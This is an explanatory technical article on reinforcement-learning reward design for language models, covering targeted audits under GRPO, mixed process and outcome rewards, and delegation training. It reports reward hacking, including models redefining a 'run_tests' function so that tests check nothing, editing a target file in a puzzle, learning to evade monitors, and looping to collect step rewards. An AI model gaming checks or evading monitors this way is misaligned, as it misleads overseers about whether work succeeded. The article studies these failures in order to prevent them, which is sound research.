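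Giving a reward of *b* works better when the group contains a correct rollout. In the earlier group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, lowering the faulty rollout's reward to 0 gave it an advantage of −0.58, because the correct rollout kept the average above zero. So the choice matters most on tasks the model can't yet solve.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, describe a training run that failed for a similar reason. A monitor caught 90% of accepted errors. Each caught error earned 0.5, the same as ordinary wrong code, and each missed one earned 3.5. Cheating therefore earned 0.8 on average, more than an honest failure, and the model learned to cheat. They calculated that raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would lower the average to −0.1, but warned that correct solutions flagged by mistake would also lose more reward.

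GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so in a fully audited group made up of errors and rejected attempts, any reward for errors below *b* reverses the update by the same amount. In one run, giving caught errors a reward of −0.25 instead of −2.5 also eliminated them.

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

An accepted error gains the most when few other attempts in its group pass, because GRPO rewards an attempt for beating the group's average. For a group of 16 in which *k* attempts pass and the rest fail, the paper gives each pass an advantage of

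√(15 × (16 − *k*) ÷ (16 × *k*)).

The last column below shows the advantage without the division by the standard deviation, if a pass earns 1 more than a failure.

| Passes in the group | Advantage of each pass | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | +0.94 |
| 2 | +2.56 | +0.88 |
| 4 | +1.68 | +0.75 |
| 8 | +0.97 | +0.50 |
| 12 | +0.56 | +0.25 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

If every pass in a group is an error, auditing the group reverses all of these advantages. Each audit then changes the update almost seven times as much in a group with one pass as in a group with 12.

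Dividing by the standard deviation makes this difference larger. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is the size of the group's update and is largest when the answers split evenly. Dividing by it therefore gives extra weight to lopsided groups, including those with a single pass. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division. Without it, the differences are smaller but the order is the same.

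Groups with few passes also tend to contain more errors, since the model often can't solve those problems honestly. Early in the LeetCode runs described below, 55–63% of the audits in such groups found an error, compared with 44–46% in randomly chosen groups.

The resulting rule works as follows:

1. The cheap check scores every attempt, and the software counts the passes in each group.
2. The software sets the budget at a fixed share of all the passes in the batch.
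3. It sorts the groups by number of passes, fewest first, and breaks ties at random.
4. It audits every pass in the first group, then in the next, for as long as the budget covers a whole group.
5. When a group is too big for the remaining budget, the software audits it with just enough probability to spend the rest on average.
6. Every caught error gets the reflected penalty.

For example, suppose four groups have 2, 3, 5 and 10 passes, and the budget is 30% of them, or 6 audits. The software audits the first two groups, which takes 5 audits. It then audits the third group with 20% probability, which adds 1 audit on average.

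The paper proves that, under one condition, no similar rule leaves less total advantage on accepted errors for the same average number of audits. Similar rules are those that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count alone and give every caught error the same reward. The condition is that the amount by which an audit lowers the total advantage never increases with the number of passes in the group. Audits then lower the total most in the groups with the fewest passes, so the developer does best by auditing those groups first.

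The condition can fail. If one attempt in 16 passes, that pass may be a rare genuine solution, and auditing it changes nothing. If most low-pass groups were like this, and most errors were in groups with many passes, the rule would waste the grading budget. The researchers checked 72 combinations of training stage, penalty and audit rate, and scored the result of each in two ways. The rule was optimal in 123 of the 144 cases and very close to optimal in the rest. But the theorem covers only a single update, and a rule that is best for one update may not be best over a whole training run.

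### Why very large deductions stop working

A developer with few audits might use inverse-probability weighting and deduct more for each caught error. As the earlier example with fines showed, GRPO's division by the standard deviation limits how much this helps, which the paper calls saturation. Under the paper's slightly different formula for the standard deviation, no advantage in a group of eight can fall below −2.47. If the audits catch an error in only one attempt, increasing its deduction moves the advantages of the other seven toward +0.35, even for attempts with errors the audits missed.

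The paper works through a group of four accepted errors, each with a reward of 1.2, and four rejected attempts, each with a reward of 0.2. The software audits each pass with 28% probability, and the weighted deduction lowers a caught error's reward to −5.94.

| | No audit | One error caught, weighted deduction | Whole group audited, reflected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught errors | – | −2.42 | −0.94 |
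| Uncaught errors | +0.94 | +0.59 | – |
| Rejected attempts | −0.94 | +0.17 | +0.94 |

The deduction discourages one error, but the update still reinforces the other three. Averaged over the random draw, the four errors have a combined advantage of about +0.1, compared with +3.7 without audits and −3.7 with a full audit. On average, then, the audits stop the update from reinforcing errors but don't make it discourage them.

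Auditing this whole group 28% of the time would do even worse, averaging about +1.6. The rule's advantage therefore comes from choosing the groups where a whole-group audit changes the update most, not from whole-group auditing in itself.

### Two ways to cheat on a coding test

Wong and colleagues built the first environment, which uses programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt mentions that a function called "run_tests" will evaluate the solution. If the response defines its own function with that name, that function replaces the real one, so a model can pass by writing a test that checks nothing. The untrained model did this, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. It learned to use the loophole within about 100 training steps, and by the end of training it cheated 79% of the time. The strict check runs the problem's real tests.

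The second environment comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, for instance, it could write 3 × 7 + 5. It can also edit the file that contains the target, so it could write 3 + 5 + 7 and change the target to 15. When Khalifa and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model that the audit experiment also used, it cheated in about 60% of responses, always by changing the target. The strict check compares the answer with the original numbers and target.

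| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Problems × attempts per step | 16 × 16 | 32 × 8 |
| Reward for a pass / a failure | 3.5 / 0.5 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Reflected penalty | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Share of passes audited | 33% | 28% |
| Accepted errors at the start | 24% | 25% |

Every run started from a model that had already learned to cheat and trained it for 40 more steps. The main comparisons had three runs with different random seeds, but many others had only one. The researchers fixed the measures and decision rules for each comparison in advance.

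### Targeted audits against random ones

The table shows the LeetCode results with the reflected penalty. The error rates are for the last ten steps.

| What the software audits | Accepted errors | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 0 |
| Random single passes | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| Random groups | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

Targeted audits removed nearly all the errors within about ten steps. Targeting also used about half as many audits, because the budget is a share of the passes, and the number of passes fell as the errors disappeared. On new problems, the models trained with random group audits cheated in 49–62% of responses, compared with 0.1–0.3% for those trained with targeted audits.

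Accuracy on new LeetCode problems was about the same with both kinds of audit, so the targeted audits mostly turned errors into visible failures instead of correct solutions. That is still useful, because the shop would rather have a migration that fails its checks than one that passes and reports a hundred times the real revenue. In Countdown-Code, a single run with random group audits ended with 50% accepted errors, and its accuracy on new problems was 5.3 percentage points lower than in the run with targeted audits.

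The reward for a caught error mattered as much as the choice of groups. In a separate set of single LeetCode runs, the software audited eight groups per step:

| Groups audited | Reward for a caught error | Accepted errors | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at random | 0.5 | 42% | 4,069 |
| 8 with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46% | 3,348 |
| 8 with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |

With a reward of 0.5, errors spread into groups where most attempts passed, and the groups with the fewest passes soon had no more errors than randomly chosen groups. With a reward of −2.5, the errors disappeared before they spread.

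Even auditing everything was not always enough when caught errors received a reward of 0.5. Three such runs ended with 21%, 1% and 8% accepted errors, while three runs with the reflected penalty ended with none. One likely reason is that a response can solve the problem and also define its own tests. Such a response passes the strict check and earns the full reward, so training reinforces the habit of defining tests, which produces an accepted error on a harder problem. After training with random group audits, the models defined their own tests on 99% of attempts at the easiest third of new problems, with an accepted-error rate of 2%. On the hardest third, they did so on 94% of attempts, with an accepted-error rate of 32%.

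The shop migration could have the same problem. An import that copies prices unchanged works for any shop whose old system already stored them in the right unit. Those migrations pass the whole-task grade, so the model learns a habit that fails when the units differ.

Random audits of a quarter of accepted answers were enough in Moya and colleagues' digit task. An adapted version of their projected correction did badly in Countdown-Code, where accepted errors rose to 65% with the projection and 15% without it. This was not a clean test, because the original projection had ruined the model within one step and the researchers had to change how it worked. But the method also keeps the easily computed reward, which pushes the model toward errors, and the correction has to outweigh that push.

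### When the budget is too small

Targeted audits still have to cover enough of the passes. In LeetCode, auditing 20% of passes worked in both runs, which ended with 0.1% and 0.3% accepted errors. At 10%, both runs failed, ending with 40% and 45% accepted errors, because the audits reversed the updates in too few groups to outweigh the errors in the rest.

A heavier penalty helped only for a while. With a reward of −11.5 for caught errors and 10% of passes audited, accepted errors fell to 2% around the middle of the run but were back at 10% by the end. When the researchers continued training from that point, accepted errors rose to 45% within ten steps. Because the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, a heavier penalty adds little in a group where all the passes are errors.

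Enlarging the correction *after* the division avoids this limit. In one run, the software multiplied the change in each audited group's advantages by 3.1, and accepted errors fell to 0.04% with 10% of passes audited. This run needed 456 audits, while the comparable run that failed needed 801, because failing runs keep producing errors to audit. The researchers had chosen 3.1 by comparing targeted audits with a full audit on a sample of tasks, so the method needs some extra grading before training starts.

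A sample like this can also help predict whether an audit plan will work. For 39 runs, the researchers used about 1,000 problems and the model from before training to calculate whether the audits would leave accepted errors with a positive or negative total advantage. The sign correctly predicted whether errors would persist or disappear in 33 of the 39 runs. The researchers had recorded their predictions before training for 16 of the 39, and 13 of those predictions were right. The other three runs ended between the thresholds for success and failure.

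The size of the total was less informative. In one test, a rule that audited parts of groups had a more negative total than the targeted rule throughout training, but it ended with 48% accepted errors, compared with 31% for the targeted rule.

Such a prediction could be impractical when each grade uses a lot of the budget. One sample in Countdown-Code contained 5,250 passes. At the shop's 40 units per whole-task grade, grading them all would take 210,000 units, almost four times as much as the audits in one of the shop's full training runs. The researchers also didn't compare their predictions with those of a simpler method.

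### The cost of noisy corrections

Two other methods suppressed accepted errors in Countdown-Code, but the resulting models solved fewer problems. Both methods are unbiased, meaning that their average update on a given batch equals the update from a full audit. The first applies inverse-probability weighting to single attempts and omits the division by the standard deviation that causes saturation.

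The second is a group-level correction, which *Audit Where Hacks Pay* takes from *Audit the group, not the patch*, a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026) about coding agents. They measured how noisy different audit schemes are on recorded attempts, but did not train a model. Their correction changes the advantages instead of the rewards:

1. The software calculates each group's advantages from the cheap check alone.
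2. It selects some groups at random, each with probability *q*, and audits every pass in them.
3. For each selected group, it calculates the advantages that a full audit would give.
4. It moves the group's advantages toward those values by the difference divided by *q*.

In the group of four errors and four rejected attempts, a full audit changes each error's advantage from +0.94 to −0.94. If *q* is 28%, an audit lowers the advantage by 1.87 ÷ 0.28, or about 6.7, to −5.7. It stays at +0.94 the other 72% of the time, so the average is −0.94, the same as under a full audit. The correction avoids saturation because it is applied after the division, but it makes each error's advantage jump between +0.94 and −5.7.

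The table compares each method's accuracy on 1,000 new problems with that of targeted audits, which used 1,403 audits in the first run.

| Method | Difference in accuracy | Audits, first run |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting of single attempts | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower | 1,341 |
| Group-level correction | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower | 1,429 |
| Group-level correction, favouring groups with few passes (one run) | 1.2 points lower | 1,498 |
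| Full audit, reflected penalty | from 2.2 points lower to 2.1 higher | 5,089 |

The full audit is the most informative comparison because the group-level correction produces the same update on average. The correction lost about 10 points of accuracy, however, while the full audit lost almost none. The loss must therefore come from the noise in the correction and from how it distributes the audits. Auditing groups more often when they had few passes recovered most of the loss, although the researchers used the 5,250 extra grades to choose the audit probabilities. They did not determine which part of the noise causes the loss.

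The length limit explains little of the gap. It cut off many of the weaker models' answers, but when the researchers let the models finish those answers, fewer than 1% were correct.

On LeetCode, the group-level correction did about as well as targeted audits. But accuracy there hardly changed even when cheating was widespread, so the test could not have shown much of a loss.

These results add to the evidence from Wang and colleagues that being correct on average is not enough. Targeted audits are biased by design, since they leave many errors in high-pass groups uncorrected. But their penalties are moderate and consistent, and at this budget that was worth the bias.

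### Strict checks that are expensive or wrong

The strict check was reliable and easy to run in both environments, so the grading budget was limited by choice. Khalifa and colleagues designed their check to be exact and easy to run so that researchers could measure cheating precisely. Whole-task grades for long tasks are usually inexact and hard to obtain.

Mistaken audits could do more harm under this rule than under random auditing, because the rule first audits groups in which very few attempts pass. Suppose only one of 16 attempts at a hard task passes, and that attempt is correct. If the audit wrongly fails it, the reflected penalty changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75, and training discourages the only solution the model has found.

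A model can also learn to exploit a weakness in the strict check. Wong and colleagues saw signs of this in runs where cheating emerged despite a monitor. The monitor's accuracy dropped by about 16 points during those runs, and in one the responses grew longer, which made the cheating harder to detect. Their follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors.

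The rule may also help less when most attempts pass. In the shop, 81% of migrations pass all four checks, so a typical group of 16 has 13 passes. Each accepted error in such a group has an advantage of only +0.47, and auditing the group takes 520 units. If the pass rate is similar for every shop, few groups will have low pass rates. The rule would be more useful if a few difficult shops accounted for most of the failures.

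The researchers tested only models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and a 40-step run is short. The run with the heavier penalty looked successful for about 15 steps before the errors returned.

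## Mixing process and outcome rewards in agents that act over many steps

Audits take reward away from faulty work. A developer can also pay for finished work that succeeds, by adding an outcome reward to the process rewards for the parts. The simplest mixture is a weighted average:

*R* = (1 − *w*)*S* + *wO*.

Here *S* is the average score on the subtask checks, *O* is the whole-task result (1 for success, 0 for failure), and *w* is the weight on the whole task.

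### How much weight the whole task needs

Suppose a shortcut raises *S* by 0.1 on average and lowers *O* by 0.3. It changes the reward by 0.1(1 − *w*) − 0.3*w*, so it lowers the reward when *w* exceeds 0.25. In general, a shortcut that raises *S* by *s* and lowers *O* by *o* lowers the reward when *w* exceeds *s* ÷ (*s* + *o*).

The threshold can be very low. In the shop example, copying prices unchanged raises the import's pass rate from 90% to 100%, which raises the average of the four checks by only 0.025. If the shortcut also cuts the share of working systems from 60% to zero, a weight of 0.04 on the whole-task outcome is enough to offset that gain.

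Grading only a sample of attempts raises the threshold for *w*. If the software grades the whole task on a random tenth of attempts and sets *O* to 0 for the rest, the first shortcut loses only 0.03 through *O* on average, so *w* must exceed 0.1 ÷ 0.13, or about 0.77.

| Share of attempts graded | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.87 |

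Inverse-probability weighting, which here multiplies each graded result by 10, brings the threshold back to 0.25, but training is no less noisy than with *w* raised to 0.77. Either way, a graded success earns 3.3 times as much as passing all the checks. The two rewards differ only by a constant factor, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

Grading every attempt in a random tenth of the groups allows fairer comparisons, but it can fail completely under GRPO. Suppose half the attempts in each group take the shortcut, and every reward matches the averages above. In an ungraded group, the shortcuts get an advantage of +1 and the careful attempts get −1. In a graded group, the signs reverse if the whole-task grade has enough weight. The shortcut's average advantage is then 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. Raising *w* further, while keeping it below 1, doesn't change this, because dividing by the standard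 deviation cancels the extra weight, as it does with large fines.

Even when every attempt is graded, a mixed reward can reinforce accepted errors. Consider a group of four attempts:

| Attempt | *S* | *O* | Advantage, *w* = 0.25 | Advantage, *O* only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 1 | 1 | +1.26 | +1.73 |
| Accepted error | 1 | 0 | +0.70 | −0.58 |
| Two rejected attempts, each | 0 | 0 | −0.98 | −0.58 |

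The accepted error earns less than the correct work but much more than the rejected attempts, so the update still makes the error more likely. Its advantage becomes negative only when *w* exceeds two thirds. If no attempt in the group works, *w* makes no difference, and GRPO reinforces whichever attempts pass the most checks.

### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which step rewards a developer can safely add to a task. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state of the task a score called its potential, Φ. Moving from state *s* to state *s*′ earns

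γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. They proved that adding this reward never changes which policies are best, and that no other form of step reward guarantees this in every environment.

The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1. The potentials of the intermediate states cancel out, leaving the final potential minus the starting one. If every finished task has a potential of 0, this total is the same for every attempt.

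In the shop, the potential could be 0.25 for each check that currently passes, so the agent would earn 0.25 whenever a check started to pass and lose 0.25 whenever it broke one. At the end, it would lose 0.25 for each check still passing. A system that passes all four checks would earn 1 along the way and lose 1 at the end, so an accepted error would end with a total of 0, the same as rejected work.

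Ordinary subtask scores are not taken back in this way. The agent keeps its point for passing the checks, so passing them becomes a goal in itself. Rewards for single actions are riskier still, because the agent can repeat the action. Ng and his co-authors describe a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. It earned reward for moving toward a goal but lost none for moving away, so it rode in circles.

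Shaping has no effect in basic GRPO. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to each attempt's total reward, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Shaping can help only when the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps, such as by using a learned baseline. Even then, the theorem covers only the best policy and does not guarantee that training will find it.

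### From checking mathematics to training agents

Early comparisons of process and outcome supervision for language models used mathematics. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on final answers alone led to about as many right answers to school math problems as feedback on each step, and needed fewer labels. But models needed step-level feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, to get the reasoning right too. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers.

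Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, so the model that wrote the solutions had no chance to learn the reward model's weaknesses. Later researchers trained agents directly on step rewards, often for actions, such as web searches, that have no single right answer. *My FAULT* (2026) notes that learned step rewards invite reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) assumes that step rewards are useful and examines how to add them to GRPO without losing the reliability of outcome rewards.

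### Giving each turn its own advantage

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to answer trivia questions in two turns. It could search Wikipedia once in the first turn, and it gave its answer in the second. A valid search earned a reward of 0.2, and results that contained the right answer earned another 0.5. The final answer earned up to 1.9, mostly for being correct and partly for its format.

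Adding these rewards together would give both turns the same advantage. Zeng and colleagues instead compared the two kinds of reward separately within each group of attempts:

advantage of the first turn = *A*(turn) + λ*A*(outcome), and

advantage of the second turn = *A*(outcome),

where λ sets how much the outcome counts in the first turn. Suppose the accepted error in the group of four is a good search followed by a wrong answer. With λ at 1, the search gets 1 − 0.58 = +0.42 and the answer gets −0.58. This is reasonable, because the search did find the answer. In the shop, the same rule would reward an import that passed the row-count check but left the prices in cents.

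### Tying step rewards to the outcome

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained search agents with an AI judge that scored each step from 0 to 1, for example on whether the search query was suitable. Their method, ReNorm, combines this score with the outcome:

step reward = step score + outcome − 1.

Step rewards range from 0 to 1 when the final answer is right and from −1 to 0 when it is wrong, so perfect steps in a failed attempt get a reward of 0.

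However, an accepted error with a perfect step score can still get a reward above the baseline. If the four steps in the group score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1. The average reward is −0.25, so the accepted error's reward of 0 is above average. When most attempts fail, training can therefore reinforce steps that only look good.

ReNorm also rewards each step in a successful attempt. Three steps that each score 0.8 receive 2.4 in total, while a single one receives 0.8. This hardly mattered in the experiment, which allowed at most two or three turns, but an agent with 60 turns could learn to add unnecessary steps.

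### Learning step rewards from outcomes

Step scores do not have to come from a separate set of rules or labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, derive them from the outcomes during training. Their method, OPRL, repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts each task several times, and the outcome reward sorts the attempts into better and worse ones.
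2. A second language model, the step judge, trains to give the better attempts a higher probability than the worse ones.
3. Each action earns β × log(*j* ÷ *a*), where *j* is the probability the judge gives the action, *a* is the probability the agent gave it, and β is a constant.
4. The software normalises the step rewards and outcome rewards separately, adds the two advantages and updates the agent.

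The judge may at first rate the steps in an accepted error highly because they resemble steps in successful attempts. In the group of four, that could again give them an advantage of about +0.42. But if a habit appears mostly in failed attempts, the judge learns to give it a lower probability and its reward falls, whereas a fixed check would keep rewarding it. The judge can learn this only from tasks with both better and worse attempts.

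The paper's theorem shows that, with a perfectly trained judge, an attempt's step rewards add up to its underlying value plus a constant. The rewards therefore preserve the best policy by reproducing the outcome. The paper calls them potential-based shaping, but Ng's shaping rewards preserve the best policy by cancelling out. The theorem does not cover the normalised advantages that OPRL uses.

### Results with and without step rewards

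All three papers compare their method with outcome rewards alone and with simply adding the step rewards to the outcome reward:

| Method and measure | Outcome only | Simple addition | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-level advantages, exact answers | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| ReNorm, exact answers on three question sets | 43% | 45% | 49% |
| OPRL, success on WebShop | 77% | 81% | 89% |

WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. On a box-pushing puzzle, OPRL had a 93% success rate, compared with 86% for outcome rewards alone. The puzzle's built-in step penalties brought the rate to only 87.5%.

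The 0% in the first row exaggerates the value of step rewards. Training probably collapsed in that run, because it ended with a worse format score than the untrained model even though format was part of its reward. The paper's abstract lists baselines of 20–30%. The OPRL row comes from single runs, but over three runs the method averaged 86.5% on WebShop, compared with 77.4% for outcome rewards alone.

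In the ReNorm experiment, using the step scores without normalisation lowered accuracy to 38%, below the result with outcome rewards alone. The choice of judge also mattered. In tests of a 7-billion-parameter agent on seven question sets, the agent gave exact answers to 40% of questions with Xu and colleagues' own judge, 33–35% with three off-the-shelf judges, and 36–38% with methods that used only outcome rewards. The specialised judge was still right about only 61% of steps in a test where roughly half were good.

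### Phasing out the step rewards

A mixture that helps early in training can do harm later. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. An AI judge scored each turn, and the software compared the score with those of other attempts at the same turn:

advantage = *A*(outcome) + λ*A*(process).

With λ fixed at 0.5, the step rewards at first improved the agent's tool use and encouraged it to look at the footage. Later, the agent reasoned for too long and made redundant tool calls. Its process reward kept rising, but it completed fewer tasks and its outcome score fell.

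In another run, the researchers kept λ at 0.5 for 20 of the 50 updates and then reduced it to zero over the next ten. In the group of four, the reduction lowers the advantage of the accepted error's steps from −0.08 to −0.58. The overall score on new films was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcome rewards alone and 0.284 for the untrained model.

Most of the improvement came from the longest type of task, adding sound and transitions, where attempts averaged more than 60 turns:

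| Training | Score on sound and transitions |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.201 |
| Fixed step rewards | 0.239 |
| Step rewards phased out | 0.293 |

On the three shorter types, fixed step rewards did worse than outcome rewards alone, and phasing out the step rewards improved on outcome rewards alone by at most 10%.

The pattern supports using step rewards for long tasks, but the evidence is limited. The longest task type had only 26 test tasks, all from the same six films. It was also the only type whose outcome score came entirely from an AI judge. That judge and the one that scored the steps were both Gemini models, though different ones, so they may have shared some biases.

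### Using step rewards only to explore

Reward-Swap Policy Optimization never uses step rewards to update the final agent. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, use them to train a temporary copy that finds solutions the agent might miss. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The software copies the agent and trains the copy for three updates on step rewards alone.
2. The copy attempts a batch of tasks.
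3. The software replaces the step rewards of these attempts with their outcome rewards and stores them.
4. The original agent trains for three updates on outcome rewards. Seven eighths of the data are its own new attempts, and one eighth are the stored attempts with the highest outcome rewards.
5. The software discards the copy and the stored attempts, and the cycle starts again.

The agent's training objective is

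*J* = (1 − α)*J*(own attempts) + α*J*(stored attempts), with α = 1/8.

If the copy produces an accepted error, the swap gives it the outcome reward of a failure. The software is then unlikely to select that attempt, because it favors the most successful ones. If the agent itself produces an accepted error, only the outcome counts, and its advantage in the group of four is −0.58.

The paper tested what happens without either kind of reward. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on WebShop with step rewards alone, its success rate rose and then fell while the step reward kept increasing. The step rewards came from a model that had learned to predict the final result, so even rewards derived from outcomes became misleading. Other runs kept the outcome reward but changed where the stored attempts came from:

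| Source of stored attempts | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 65.1% |
| The agent's own earlier attempts | 57.0% |
| A copy trained on outcome rewards | 64.1% |
| A copy trained on step rewards (RSPO) | 70.6% |

The third row controls for RSPO's extra practice. By its published settings, RSPO generates about 2.3 times as many attempts as GRPO for the same number of updates to the final agent. The copy trained on outcome rewards provided the same extra attempts but did not help, so the benefit seems to come from the different solutions that step rewards encourage. But success rates varied by 4 to 6 points between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. RSPO also improved success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 69.0% to 74.7%.

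RSPO is sensitive to its settings. Training the copy for ten updates per cycle instead of three removed the benefit. Choosing stored attempts at random cut the success rate to 12.8%, probably because most of the early ones were failures. RSPO also needs outcome rewards for the copy's attempts, so it uses about 46% more of them than GRPO with the same settings. WebShop computes these rewards automatically, but in the shop each one would take 40 units.

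### Paying for steps only when the outcome is good

Some systems use the outcome as a gate, so that step rewards count only if the final result is good enough. In Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), *OpenReward*, the agent compares two long answers and can search for evidence before choosing the better one. Its reward is

*R* = *O* + λ*T* if the choice is right, and 0 otherwise,

where *T* is a score for choosing suitable tools and λ is 0.5. An attempt with perfect searches and a wrong choice therefore earns nothing. In the group of four, the accepted error gets −0.58, the same as with outcome rewards alone.

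Hu and colleagues removed each component in turn. Without the tool score, the agent stopped searching and became less accurate. Without the gate, it searched far too much, probably because good searches earned reward even when the final choice was wrong. Doubling λ made no significant difference.

A gate cannot help an agent that almost never succeeds. In the earlier example of a task with four parts, a strict gate would give every attempt in about 81% of groups a reward of 0, which brings back the problem that splitting the task was meant to solve. Verma found that a gate stopped reward hacking in his training runs, but he measured the outcome with partial credit, so a reasonable share of attempts passed the gate. For harder tasks, he suggests training on examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

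A gate with a lower threshold opens more often but protects less. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to fix software bugs in at most 15 turns. The outcome reward was 10 for a working fix, 0 for one that failed the tests, −1 for an empty submission and −2 for no submission. Each turn could earn up to 0.4 for correct formatting and tool use.

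Simply adding these rewards encouraged the agent to keep going. An agent that used all 15 turns and submitted nothing could earn 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4 points, while one that submitted a faulty fix on turn 8 could earn only 3.2. During training, the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4%, and the agent often repeated the same search command until it ran out of turns.

Sun and colleagues then gave step rewards only if the agent submitted a change to the code. The submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 updates, but the agent still fixed only 0.2% of the bugs, the same as before. Under this rule, an attempt with perfect steps keeps all its step rewards even if the fix is faulty. A stricter rule, which gave step rewards only for working fixes, also avoided the collapse, but submissions rose more slowly.

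Another way to stop agents from collecting step rewards is to use only penalties. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) includes rules that can only subtract reward, for example when an agent runs the same command three times in a row or prints text unrelated to the task. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a similar system in which a faulty step gets less credit if the attempt succeeds, but no smaller penalty if it fails. Under either system, good steps add no reward to a failed attempt. Both systems detect visible mistakes, such as malformed tool calls, but neither would detect prices in the wrong unit.

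Gates are harder to use when the developer can grade only a sample of attempts. If the gate stays closed for ungraded attempts, a 10% sample leaves at least nine tenths of attempts without any step reward. If it stays open, an accepted error keeps its step rewards nine times out of ten. To cancel the average gain from such errors, the software would have to deduct ten times the step rewards after each failed grade, which would add the same noise as other large, rare penalties.

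## Two systems that train delegation: Kimi K2.5 and Recursive Agent Optimization

In the shop example, the developer divides the migration into four parts before training starts. An agent can also learn to divide a task itself, and its reward then has to depend on both how well it splits the work and how well the pieces turn out. Two systems from 2026 take different approaches to this. Kimi K2.5 trains only the agent that hands out the work, and rewards it mainly for the finished task. Recursive Agent Optimization trains every agent and can reward each one for its own piece.

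### Three rewards for the agent in charge

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a paper by the company's Kimi Team, explains how the model learned to delegate. One agent, the orchestrator, can create sub-agents, assign them tasks and write instructions for each. The sub-agents work in parallel and report back. When Moonshot announced the model, it said one job could use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls.

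The orchestrator's reward is

*r* = λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish) + *r*(performance).

The last term scores the finished task. Trained on that term alone, the orchestrator may learn to do everything itself, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. This probably happens because its first attempts at delegation go badly and earn little reward. The first term counters serial collapse by rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. But the orchestrator could collect that reward by creating many sub-agents with pointless tasks, so the second term rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents finish.

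The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the finished task. Zhao and colleagues phased out their step rewards for film editing in much the same way. Moonshot has not published the starting weights. If both were 0.2 and both extra terms were at their maximum of 1, a working migration by four sub-agents would earn 1.4 early in training and 1 at the end, while an accepted error would earn 0.4 and then 0.

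The Kimi Team also limited the number of "critical steps", which measure how long a job takes when agents work at the same time. For each stage of the job, the software adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest sub-agent's steps).

Suppose the schema has to come first and takes 20 steps. The import, the interface and the report then run in parallel, taking 60, 20 and 20 steps, and the orchestrator uses one step per stage. The agents take 122 steps in total, but only 21 + 61 = 82 are critical. Splitting the import into two halves of 30 steps reduces the critical steps to 52. Adding another sub-agent with a five-step task doesn't change the number of critical steps, so the limit gives the orchestrator no reason to add one.

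The training tasks encouraged delegation too. Many required more searching or reading than one agent could do within its step limit, although the prompts contained no instruction for the orchestrator to work in parallel.

### Why the Kimi Team froze the sub-agents

The Kimi Team ran the sub-agents on fixed earlier versions of the model and excluded their outputs from the training updates. The team gave two reasons. Credit assignment is difficult because a correct final answer can come despite a sub-agent's mistake, and a wrong one doesn't mean that every sub-agent failed. Training all the agents together can also be unstable.

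Freezing helps with stability because a given plan stays equally good. If the sub-agents were learning too, an assignment that failed last week might succeed today, and the orchestrator would be comparing plans against a moving standard. (The Kimi Team did make one change along the way, starting with small sub-agents to save resources and switching to larger ones later.)

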